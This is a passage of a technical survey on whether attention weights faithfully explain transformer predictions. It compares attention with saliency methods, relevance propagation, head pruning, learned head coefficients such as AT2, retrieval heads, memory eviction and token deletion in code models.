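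Rescaling in either order does not fix the other problems. The heatmap still omits the value vectors, its positions still contain information from several words, and punctuation or other later tokens may also be sinks. In an encoder, the deleted token may also have held some of the information the researcher is looking for. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) warns against drawing conclusions from word-to-word attention alone if special tokens matter when the model runs, because [CLS] may hold some of the sentence structure.

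## Tests of attention on transformer language models

Attention sinks show that a transformer can give a token a large weight almost regardless of its content, but mapping the weights doesn't test whether the model relies on the tokens that receive them. Researchers have tested reliance by comparing attention with other ways of scoring tokens, changing the attention weights and observing the output, and removing whole heads.

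### Methods built to score inputs

Bastings and Filippova argue that most papers on attention as explanation aim to show a developer which input tokens mattered most to a prediction, often without stating this goal or user. The developer needs a faithful answer, so Bastings and Filippova recommend saliency methods, which are designed to score inputs, and see no case for using attention instead. Convenience is a weak argument for attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They add that researchers often judge attention by its agreement with gradients, although anyone who trusts gradients as a standard could use them directly.

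Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity from saliency. Suppose a model's score is $3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 2$. The gradients are 3 and 1, so the score is more sensitive to $x_1$. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0.3 and 2, which are the amounts the inputs actually contribute. A further method, integrated gradients, deals with models whose output has levelled off, so that even a decisive word has a gradient close to zero. It moves the input in $m$ small steps from a neutral baseline $b$, such as all zeros, to the real input $x$, and averages the gradients along the way:

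$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)$$

They admit that some saliency methods give unintuitive results, and that one number per token can't fully explain a nonlinear model. They also consider the role of attention heads a legitimate research topic.

Defenders of attention can reply that the alternatives fail too. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison described in the survey by Bibal and colleagues in their paper *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. They trained DistilBERT and BiLSTM classifiers on five datasets, then used attention and five saliency methods to rank the tokens in 500 texts from each dataset. They used attention rollout for DistilBERT and raw attention weights for the BiLSTM. The table gives the range of mean Kendall correlations across datasets. DeepLIFT compares each activation with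 its value on a reference input, and Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are two approximations of SHAP.

| Methods compared | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and each of the five others | 0.05–0.27 | 0.01–0.32 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.11–0.29 | 0.21–0.65 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05–0.22 | 0.25–0.87 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04–0.18 | 0.22–0.81 |

On DistilBERT, even two approximations of the same quantity barely agreed, so a low correlation with one of these methods is weak evidence against attention. For the BiLSTM, the five saliency methods had correlations of 0.44 to 0.97 with one another on the two film review datasets, but only 0.11 to 0.25 with attention. The reply is therefore stronger for transformers than for the recurrent classifiers that started the dispute.

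Rank correlation also exaggerates the disagreement between methods. In one review that Neely and colleagues show, almost every method highlights the word "technically", but the average correlation is 0.01 because the methods rank the unimportant words differently.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes a way to test saliency methods without treating one of them as the standard. The researcher plants a shortcut in a classifier's training data and so knows which words a good method should highlight. Some versions of methods that earlier work had dismissed did better than the supposedly superior ones. A developer who accepts Bastings and Filippova's advice therefore still has to find out which saliency method works for their model.

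### Comparison with random tokens

Basu and Chakraborty used their win rate to compare attention and gradients with random tokens. The win rate depends on how much of the prediction survives when only the top 20% of tokens remain:

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

In a film review example, the model gives the positive label a probability of 0.78 for the full text, 0.50 for an empty text and 0.72 for "gorgeous seductive" alone. The score is the increase over the empty text from those two words divided by the increase from the full text, or $0.22/0.28 = 0.79$. The win rate is the share of 50 random sets of the same size that score lower.

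They measured win rates for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using up to 500 texts per dataset. The table gives the win rates in percent when they deleted all other tokens, with attention first and gradients second.

| Model | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDb) | Sentence inference (e-SNLI) | News topics (AG News) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 56.0 | 44.0 / 42.6 | 64.0 / 29.5 | 70.8 / 48.7 |
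| LFM2 | 45.4 / 41.8 | 50.3 / 54.0 | 66.6 / 45.3 | 57.0 / 49.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 42.4 | 71.3 / 68.6 | 86.4 / 83.7 | 56.0 / 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 46.0 | 52.5 / 47.4 | 85.2 / 97.2 | 47.5 / 42.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 55.4 | 94.9 / 91.4 | 77.3 / 53.9 | 62.2 / 55.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 47.4 | 83.8 / 78.4 | 71.1 / 50.7 | 51.7 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 40.5 | 84.6 / 70.2 | 63.7 / 55.2 | 49.4 / 39.1 |

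Attention had a higher win rate than gradients in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Eighteen of the 56 win rates are below 50%, which is worse than chance, and 14 of those are for gradients. But nine of the 18 are within five points of 50%, and Basu and Chakraborty report margins of error of about 2 to 5 points, so some of these explanations may be no worse than random. The clearest failures occur when gradients select function words at the start of a sentence. For "gorgeous, witty, seductive", Llama 3.1 8B's gradients selected the word "a", which beat none of the random sets.

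These results only partly support the reply to Bastings and Filippova. Basu and Chakraborty left out integrated gradients for the largest models because of memory limits. In a smaller test on BERT, LIME and integrated gradients both preserved more of the prediction than attention did on short reviews (0.62 and 0.49, against 0.40), but less on long ones (0.18 and 0.15, against 0.39).

Attention's results also vary too much to trust without checking. Attention did worse than chance in four of 28 combinations when the other tokens were deleted, and in seven when they were replaced. Rewording the prompt moved GPT-2's win rate on short reviews between 43% and 73%. On French reviews, attention scored 16% for GPT-2 and 81% for Llama 3.1 8B. All these figures use weights averaged over every layer and head, so individual heads could do much better. The figures also measure whether the top tokens are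 enough to preserve a prediction, which is slightly different from whether the prediction changes without them.

Neely and colleagues suggest asking people whether an explanation matches their intuition. That would test plausibility, which had almost no correlation with faithfulness in Basu and Chakraborty's data.

### Relevance propagation with fixed weights

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a saliency method that divides the model's output score among the inputs to the last layer in proportion to their contributions, then does the same for each earlier layer until it reaches the tokens. Attention complicates this division because a head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input.

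*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared two existing rules for assigning credit in attention. AttnLRP gives half of the credit to the value vectors and half to the attention weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and gives all the credit to the value vectors.

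When credit is split equally at each multiplication, the credit each number gets depends on the order in which the network multiplies them. For example, if a network computes $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ by multiplying the first two numbers first, they get 6 each and the third gets 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the first number gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Leave-one-out gives all three numbers equal credit in both networks, because setting any of them to zero removes the whole 24.

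You and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on short and long film reviews and correlated each method's scores with leave-one-out, blocking attention to one token at a time:

| Method | Short reviews (SST) | Long reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Treating the weights as constants more than doubled the correlation on short reviews but made almost no difference on long ones. When You and colleagues changed the rule in one layer at a time, the largest gains on short reviews came around layers 6 and 10 of 12.

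This is surprising, because removing a token does change the attention weights on the others. The likely explanation is that AttnLRP estimates this effect badly. Its softmax rule approximates the effect of small changes, and removing a token is a large change. The rule also multiplies credit by each position's raw score, so adding the same number to every score would change the credit but not the attention weights.

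CP-LRP uses attention weights to assign credit to value vectors, then follows those vectors through the rest of the network, so the result doesn't show that attention heatmaps are reliable on their own. Rollout, which uses only the weights, had correlations close to zero. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) also proposes a method that uses more than attention, combining it with gradients at each token a decoder generates.

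Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard here too. You et al. also removed tokens cumulatively, from most to least important and then in reverse, and measured the gap between the two curves. On long reviews, leave-one-out did worse, with a gap of 3.14 compared with 6.75 for CP-LRP and 6.36 for AttnLRP. Long reviews often repeat their evidence, so the effect of removing one word can be a poor guide to the effect of removing many.

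### Raising attention to chosen tokens

Directly changing attention weights shows whether they affect the output. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tried this with function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation). They hypothesized that these tokens relay context from earlier in a text. If the tokens do this through the attention they receive, increasing that attention should help.

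They added a bias to the scores before the softmax:

$$A'(q,j) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B(j)\right)[q,j]$$

Here $B(j)$ is $\delta$ for a function token and 0 for any other token, in every layer and head. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that adding a bias is equivalent to multiplying the weights by a factor and rescaling them. The largest bias, $\delta = 2$, corresponds to a factor of 7.4.

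At that setting, Dangal and Shakya report that attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. They measured the effects in percentage points, with positive numbers for improvement:

| Model | Random seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement; at best +0.33 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harm, up to −5.03 |
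| OPT-1.3B | 5 | From +2.82 at 15 tokens to −1.53 at 40; about zero overall |

They conclude that average attention is largely descriptive, and that function tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain. Their other experiments give this some support. Replacing prepositions in OPT did more damage than replacing random content words at 16 of 21 distances, so OPT seems to rely on prepositions even though extra attention to them brought no overall gain.

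But a model can rely on a token and already give it the right amount of attention. In that case, raising the weight might not help even if the original weight was important. Lowering the weight would be a more direct test.

The experiment was also limited to models with at most 3.2 billion parameters, two of which were run with only two seeds. The largest harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B came from the smallest bias, 0.1, which can raise a token's weight by no more than about 11%, so this harm may be noise. Using the same bias for all heads could help in some and hurt in others. Dangal and Shakya checked the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although most of their null results are for longer distances.

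Even the size of the shift is uncertain. If function tokens held half of a head's attention, a bias of 2 should raise each one's weight by 76%, far more than the reported 16 to 24%. The reported starting values are almost the same as the paper's averages for all tokens at that distance, so the measurement may have included tokens other than function tokens. The paper also gives the results as changes in "degradation", a term it defines by attention weights but elsewhere applies to predictions. It is unclear which meaning applies here.

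A further experiment tested whether a model's attention to distant tokens predicts how well it retrieves information from them. Each model read four invented facts and had to rank the right name above three others. With the target 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials, LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10%. Dangal and Shakya take the gap between OPT and LLaMA as evidence against a link between attention and retrieval. But attention had fallen by 82% at that distance in OPT, 90% in LLaMA and 92% in GPT-2, so the model that kept the most attention also retrieved best. These results are consistent with a link, though three models are too few to establish one.

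Other researchers have improved model behaviour with very similar interventions. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) adds a fixed bias towards the instructions in a prompt, also across all heads, and models follow the instructions better. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) raises attention to the instructions only when it falls below a target share, and reports consistent gains in seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Attention weights can therefore affect what a model does. The benefit probably depends on whether the chosen tokens contain something the model would otherwise underuse, which is more likely for a neglected instruction than for a comma.

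### Removing whole heads

Removing a head tests its entire output, including the value vectors. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads by multiplying their outputs by a mask $\xi_h$ set to 0. They removed each of the 96 encoder heads in an English-to-French translation model, one at a time. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those improved it.

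Keeping only the best attention head in a single layer caused no significant loss in BERT, whichever of the 12 layers was tested. In a translation model, most layers could also be reduced to one head with little loss, but doing this to the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU points.

To remove heads from the whole model, Michel and colleagues ranked them by how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to the mask:

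$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

The absolute value keeps texts where a head helps from cancelling out those where it hurts. Removing 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT caused no noticeable damage, but performance dropped sharply when more were removed. Many heads can thus be removed individually but not together, just as either of two sentences that state the same fact can be cut, but not both.

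*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) went further by training the model while removing heads. The researchers gave each head a gate and added a penalty for every gate that stayed open. An English-to-Russian model lost only 0.15 BLEU points when they removed 38 of its 48 encoder heads. The last heads removed mostly attended to neighbouring or grammatically related words. Some of the remaining heads took on additional functions as others were removed, so the experiment shows how few heads the task requires but doesn't measure how many the original model used.

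Voita and colleagues also compared each head's importance, estimated with LRP, with its average highest attention weight. The two agreed fairly well, so heads that concentrate on one token tend to matter more. The exception was the most important head in the first layer, whose attention was spread out. It tended to attend to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, the rarest word received this head's highest weight in 66% of sentences containing an uncommon word.

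A head's importance also depends on the input text. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work on Llama 2 7B in which removing a head affected the loss on code from GitHub but not on Wikipedia articles. The paper's own scores for detecting inactive heads use value vectors and head outputs as well as attention weights.

### From important heads to important tokens

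Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, scored tokens by combining a head's effect with its attention to them. Their model continued number sequences with repeating differences. One sequence contains 411, 417, 409 and ends with 444, 450. The last step is +6, and the earlier +6 was followed by −8, so the next number is 442.

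To measure a head's effect, they ran the model on a sequence consisting only of 100s and inserted the head's output from the real sequence. The effect $\lambda$ is the resulting rise in the probability of 92, which is 100 with the correct difference added. They then multiplied it by the head's attention to token $t$ and the length of that token's value vector, and averaged over $N$ sequences:

$$TI_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n\, \alpha_{n,t}\, \lVert V_{n,t} \rVert$$

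The five highest-scoring tokens were all necessary for the calculation, including 444, 450, 417 and 409 in this example. A separate experiment, which inserted hidden states instead of head outputs, confirmed that the position of 409 was important.

Chowdhury and colleagues also swapped the keys of 417 and 409, which redirects attention while leaving the value vectors in place. The right answer became less probable and the answer favoured by the swap became more probable, but the right answer remained the more probable of the two. Attention therefore influenced the choice but did not fully determine it.

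These findings apply to 100 sequences that the model continued correctly. The model's average error over 10,000 sequences was 4.27, compared with about 5 for repeating the last number, so it may often use a different method or none.

Multiplying the two quantities is reasonable, but a head's importance is different from a token's. A head's importance is the effect of removing its output, which combines information from many tokens, while a token's importance is the effect of removing it from the input, from which it influences the model's output through many heads and its own residual connection.

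Suppose a model classifies the sentiment of "The film was not good", and two heads each give "not" 90% of their attention. If either head is enough for a negative prediction, removing only one doesn't change the prediction, so each appears unimportant when tested alone. A score that multiplied attention by the effect of removing each head would therefore be zero for "not", even though deleting the word would reverse the prediction.

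Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem by inserting head outputs, since either head could then restore the answer by itself. But their method would miss two heads that work only in combination. Yoo and colleagues found a useful head that gave most of its attention to a sink token, but this doesn't mean the token's content mattered.

Researchers also usually average a head's importance over a dataset, but a heatmap shows attention for one text, where a head that rarely matters may determine the prediction. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead use removal experiments to learn how much each head's attention should count.

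## Using attention to predict which text can be removed

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), uses removal experiments to fit a coefficient for each attention head, so that the combined attention weights predict the effect of removing a sentence.

AT2 builds on ContextCite, a 2024 method from some of the same researchers. ContextCite works much like LIME, but it removes random sets of sentences from the context and fits one coefficient per sentence to the changes in the answer's probability. It uses a penalty to push most coefficients to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. The remaining coefficients are the sentences' scores.

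ContextCite is a strong baseline. On two question-answering datasets, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that it had the highest linear datamodeling score of the methods compared, although a method based on leave-one-out was better at finding the single most important removal. But ContextCite needs dozens of extra model runs for every answer and can't reuse what it learns from one text on the next.

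### One coefficient for each head

AT2's coefficients belong to heads instead of sentences, so they can be reused on new texts. For a generated answer $Y$ and a source $s$, which can be a sentence or a single token, AT2 first pools the attention of each head $h$, then adds up the heads:

$$a_h(s) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i \in Y}\sum_{j \in s} \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s)$$

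The pooled value $a_h(s)$ is the total weight that an average answer token gives to the source in head $h$, and $\theta_h$ is the head's coefficient. Training has four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt, and AT2 records the attention weights.
2. AT2 removes each source with a probability of one half, by blocking attention to it in every layer, and measures the new probability of the same answer. It repeats this 32 times.
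3. For each removal, it adds up the scores of the remaining sources as a prediction.
4. It adjusts the coefficients so that, across all training examples, the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Suppose a context has two sentences, "The ferry leaves at nine on weekdays" and "On Sundays it leaves at ten", and the model correctly answers "ten" to a question about Sunday. One head gives 0.70 to the weekday sentence and 0.10 to the Sunday sentence. Another gives them 0.10 and 0.40. Plain averaging scores the sentences 0.40 and 0.25, which is the wrong order. If training sets the coefficients to 0.1 and 2, the scores become

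$$0.1 \times 0.70 + 2 \times 0.10 = 0.27, \qquad 0.1 \times 0.10 + 2 \times 0.40 = 0.81$$

| Sentences kept | Probability of "ten" | Log-odds | Sum of average weights | Sum of AT2 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.65 | 1.08 |
| Sunday only | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| weekday only | 0.08 | −2.44 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| neither | 0.05 | −2.94 | 0 | 0 |

The AT2 sums have a correlation of 0.98 with the log-odds. The average weights put the wrong sentence first but still have a correlation of 0.63. All their scores are positive, so removing more text lowers the sum, and it also lowers the probability. A method can therefore get a moderate correlation in this kind of test even if it ranks the sentences badly.

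### Results in language models

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples per dataset, with 32 removals each, for 64,000 runs of the model. ContextCite, with 256 removals per answer, would use the same number of runs to explain 250 answers. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four datasets of summaries and questions about documents, and a distilled reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, on two other datasets, where the sources included the model's own intermediate reasoning. Each test used 400 examples per dataset and measured the linear datamodeling score and the drop in log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources.

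AT2 did better than gradients and plain averaging throughout, and about as well as per-example fitting with many removals. Training starts with equal coefficients for all heads, which is the same as averaging, so the improvement over averaging comes entirely from learning how much weight to give each head. AT2 performed similarly whether its training examples came from the task itself or from a general dataset, and coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for whole sentences. Scoring a new answer took less than half as long as one run of the model.

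Averaging did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, the model answers a question about an American football game by listing Neil Rackers's field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. AT2 and per-example fitting pick out tokens related to this statement, while averaging gives its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to choose which passages to keep in questions from HotpotQA, where two passages contain the needed facts and the others are distractors. The model then answered again from the kept passages alone. Over 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than choosing passages by average attention or by per-example fitting with 32 removals. The improvement makes AT2 useful, but it also reveals errors in the scores, because if discarding low-scoring passages changes an answer, those passages had together influenced the original one.

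### Results in image models

In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to four models that reason about images. They grouped image patches into regions such as objects and blocks of text, and learned one coefficient per attention head from the effects of blocking random regions. The table gives their averages for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking over five kinds of task.

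| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Learned coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

The other three models gave almost the same pattern. The top-5 drop was more than three times as large with learning as with averaging, and learning matched methods that take about a hundred times as long. Random numbers scored 0.31, probably because, as in the ferry example, removing more regions does more damage, so even random positive scores correlate with the outcome. Average attention scored 0.40, which is therefore only slightly better than chance.

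The coefficients transferred less well here. When Kang and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of task, the datamodeling score was 0.70 to 0.74. It fell to 0.53 to 0.65 on other kinds of task, though training on a mixture brought it back up. They also trained only on examples that the model had answered correctly. In reasoning that led to a wrong answer, the match between predicted and actual effects worsened about a fifth of the way through, so the predictions are less reliable for the errors that someone debugging the model would most want to inspect.

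### Why averaging works for some models

Cohen-Wang and colleagues don't explain why averaging fails for Phi-3.5-mini, but the reason may be visible in the learned coefficients. In that model, the largest coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers, while in the other two they are spread more evenly. If only the middle layers contain a useful signal, averaging all layers will dilute it.

A large coefficient for a head doesn't prove that the model depends on that head, because the coefficient also corrects for scale. A head that gives 95% of its attention to a sink has only 5% left for everything else, so it needs a large coefficient to affect the score.

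Research on retrieval heads shows more clearly what an informative head does. Wu and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2024, hid a sentence containing an answer in a long, irrelevant text and asked the model for the answer. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes, they scored each head by how often it took part in copying the hidden sentence. A head does this when it concentrates its attention on the token in the text that the model is about to write. According to *DySCO* (2026), typically fewer than 5% of a model's heads behave this way.

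In a retrieval head, a high weight on a token is fairly good evidence that the model relies on it, because the model then writes the token the head attends to. Removal experiments support this link. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues sharply reduced factual accuracy on long texts when they masked retrieval heads, but not when they masked other heads.

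*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) found the same kind of dependence in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both text and images. Masking the top 5% of retrieval heads, 58 in all, caused severe failures at every text length. The heads identified with texts of 8,000 tokens overlapped only partly with those identified at 128,000. Masking the heads identified at 8,000 tokens reduced accuracy on the longest texts to 9.1% for text and zero for images. Masking those identified at 128,000 reduced both to zero on the shorter texts. So a head can be necessary for a task even if a test on that task doesn't identify it.

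The share of retrieval heads also depends on a model's design. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) compared models of the same size with different numbers of heads. Models with fewer, wider heads had a higher proportion of retrieval heads and found information in long texts more reliably, although their training loss was about the same. This difference could make averaging attention across heads work for one model and fail for another that performs equally well on ordinary text.

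Copying is a narrow test, however, because a model that infers "Sunday" from "the day after Saturday" has no matching token to attend to. *DySCO* therefore selects heads that attend strongly from the question to the relevant text in realistic tasks. AT2 is more general still, since it gives weight to any head whose attention predicts the effect of removing text.

### Influence through other tokens

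Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that their scores capture only first-order effects and miss interactions between input tokens. If one token passes its information to a second, and the model attends only to the second when it writes the answer, the first may get a low score even though removing it would change the answer. They add that attention contributes to the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not only the one the model writes. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 probably attends to evidence for both, whichever it writes.

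Cheng and colleagues found a case where it makes a very large difference which position's attention is used. Their classifiers generate no text and give their answer at the last position of the prompt. The researchers adapted AT2 to read attention from that position and compared it with their own method, which adds the average attention from several preceding positions. They tested both methods on 3,279 questions for which people had marked evidence in the documents. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method ranked marked evidence first. Jeff-1.1-Large and Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B are Gemma and Qwen models trained further as classifiers.

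| Method | Jeff-1.1-Large | Gemma-4-31B | Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from last position, no training | 15.6 | 16.6 | 23.5 | 16.2 |
| Attention from last four positions, no training | 76.4 | 80.9 | 12.6 | 13.5 |
| AT2, last position | 54.9 | 41.5 | 67.3 | 45.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 90.3 | 88.9 | 85.1 | 77.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 78.4 | 62.9 | 80.4 | 73.2 |
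| ContextCite, 128 removals | 86.4 | 79.2 | 87.1 | 81.2 |

Random ranking would succeed on 9.9% of questions. In the Gemma models, adding three earlier positions raised the success of untrained attention from about 16% to about 80%. This suggests that the earlier positions collect the evidence and the last position gets it from them. In the Qwen models, the same sum did little better than chance, but learned coefficients recovered most of the evidence. The weights contained the information only in some heads and positions.

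On Jeff-1.1-Large, AT2 succeeded on only 38.2% of questions when it could use every head, compared with 54.9% without the heads that can attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. Training could in principle have set the coefficients of unhelpful heads to zero, but the training texts had a median of only 197 tokens, so those heads could usually attend to the whole text. The test texts had a median of 1,190 tokens, which probably made the coefficients learned for those heads misleading.

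Cheng and colleagues' method was also sensitive to small changes in its settings. On one model, with questions about financial reports, the success rate fell from 93.5% to 69.3% when the method used eight preceding positions instead of seven.

Text that the model has already written can also carry influence. Suppose a prompt gives a ticket price and the size of a group, and the model writes "That makes twelve euros" before its final answer, "twelve". If the final answer gives 0.8 of its attention to the intermediate sentence and 0.2 to the group size, the price appears to play no part. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, correct for this by following every path back to the prompt. If the intermediate sentence draws 0.6 from the price and 0.4 from the group size, the totals are

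$$0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48, \qquad 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

This resembles attention rollout, but it works across written tokens instead of layers and can start from any attribution method. It made several methods more faithful, with average gains of up to 40%. Walker and Ewetz did not compare it with AT2. They also set negative scores to zero, so their totals can't show that a piece of text counted against an answer.

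AT2's training does not measure this indirect influence, because it removes text without changing the earlier sentences of the answer. If the answer already contains "That makes twelve euros", the model would write "twelve" even without the ticket price. So the model counts as relying on the price only if the experiment lets it rewrite that sentence.

### Relevant text that the answer doesn't depend on

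Cheng and colleagues trained their coefficients only to predict leave-one-out effects, yet the resulting attention scores matched human-marked evidence better than leave-one-out did on all eight models in their main comparison. To find out why, they measured how the answer's probability changed when they removed the marked passages one at a time and all together. Where removing a single marked passage lowered the probability by at least 0.05, the two methods differed by only 1.2 and 4.6 points in the two models studied. Where no single passage had that effect, the attention scores were ahead by 20 to 42 points.

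Some of these questions had redundant evidence, which leave-one-out misses. But the model could answer others without the document. In those cases, attention still pointed to the relevant passage, which is useful as a citation, but it would be wrong to claim that the model relied on it.

Other attribution methods have a related problem. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* used their scores, including ContextCite's, to judge whether a model had drawn on the context or on knowledge from training, and none of the methods did better than chance.

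Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, moves further from reliance by training on human highlights instead of removal effects. A small network takes 24 attention weights for each token from BERT's last layer, 12 from the classification token to the word and 12 in the opposite direction, and predicts whether a person would mark the word as important. For two of the three tasks, a language model supplied the highlights for training, but people annotated all the test texts. Mihaila trained on two tasks and tested on the third, using an F1 score for the overlap with human highlights:

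| Method | Sentiment | Grammaticality | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Average attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Best of 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Trained network | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

The network had the highest score on every task. On the grammaticality task, random selection beat all 12 existing methods. One reason may be that the existing methods had to mark a fixed number of words, 15 here, while the network could choose how many to mark. On a measure based only on the word ranking, some gradient-based methods were slightly better than the network on two of the three tasks.

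These results show that attention patterns can help predict which words people find important, even on a new task. They measure plausibility, or how well the highlighted words match people's choices, so a network trained this way could highlight the words a person would choose even if BERT relied on different ones.

### Discarding tokens from memory

When a language model processes a long text, its stored keys and values can fill a computer's memory. Attention weights can also be used to choose which tokens to remove from this store, without any training. H2O, a method from 2023, keeps the most recent tokens and those that have received the most attention so far, and discards the rest. SnapKV, from 2024, selects tokens separately for each head, using only the attention from the end of the prompt, where the question often appears.

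Accumulated attention favours early tokens, because more positions can attend to them. Suppose every position in a 1,000-token text spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. The first token accumulates $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{1000} = 7.49$, while the 900th accumulates only 0.11. A ranking by accumulated attention would put the first token far ahead, although each position weighted all the tokens it could attend to equally. SnapKV largely avoids this by counting attention only from the last part of the prompt.

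Later methods adjust the attention weights or treat some heads differently from others. KVCompose, which multiplies the weights by the length of the value vectors, had mixed results, as described earlier. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* describes a method that keeps the full context only for retrieval heads. Most other heads attend mainly to nearby tokens, so they lose little when the model discards distant ones. Like AT2's coefficients, this choice of heads is based on what each head does across many texts rather than on its attention to each token in one text.

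When a model still answers correctly after discarding most of its stored tokens, the high-attention tokens it kept were enough for that answer. The model may still have relied on the discarded tokens, because later positions may have absorbed their information before the model discarded them. For example, a model could discard the stored vectors for "not" in a review and still classify the review correctly, because the hidden state at "good" already reflects the negation. Deleting "not" from the text before the model reads it could reverse the answer.

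Methods that keep high-attention tokens may also succeed partly because they keep attention sinks, which usually rank near the top. Xiao and colleagues showed that removing the first few tokens from memory can make a language model fail, even though the content of those tokens hardly matters. The methods avoid this failure whether or not they identify the words that matter.

Failures are equally hard to interpret. Suppose a long document mentions a door code once, no later sentence refers to it, and the user asks for the code only after the model has discarded the sentence containing it. The low attention accurately reflected that the model hadn't needed the code so far, but it couldn't be used to predict the next question. SnapKV's selection can fail in the same way if a user asks a second question about a different part of the document.

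## Removing low-attention tokens from source code

When a language model discards a token from memory, later positions may already contain its information. In a stricter test, researchers have deleted low-attention tokens from source code before the model processes it. Three studies published between 2022 and 2025 reached conflicting conclusions about whether attention weights identify the code tokens that matter.

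All three use CodeBERT and CodeT5, two pre-trained code models. CodeBERT is an encoder with 12 layers and 125 million parameters. It learned from functions and their comments by filling in masked tokens and detecting replaced ones. CodeT5 also has a decoder, so it can generate text. To fine-tune either model for a task, researchers train it further on examples of that task.

The studies also share two tasks, both using functions and comments from GitHub. In code search, the model takes a description and a function as input and predicts whether they match. The score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct function in the results. It is 1 if the correct function always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. In code summarization, the model generates a one-sentence description of a function, and BLEU measures its overlap with the programmer's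 own comment. CodeBERT needs an added decoder to generate text.
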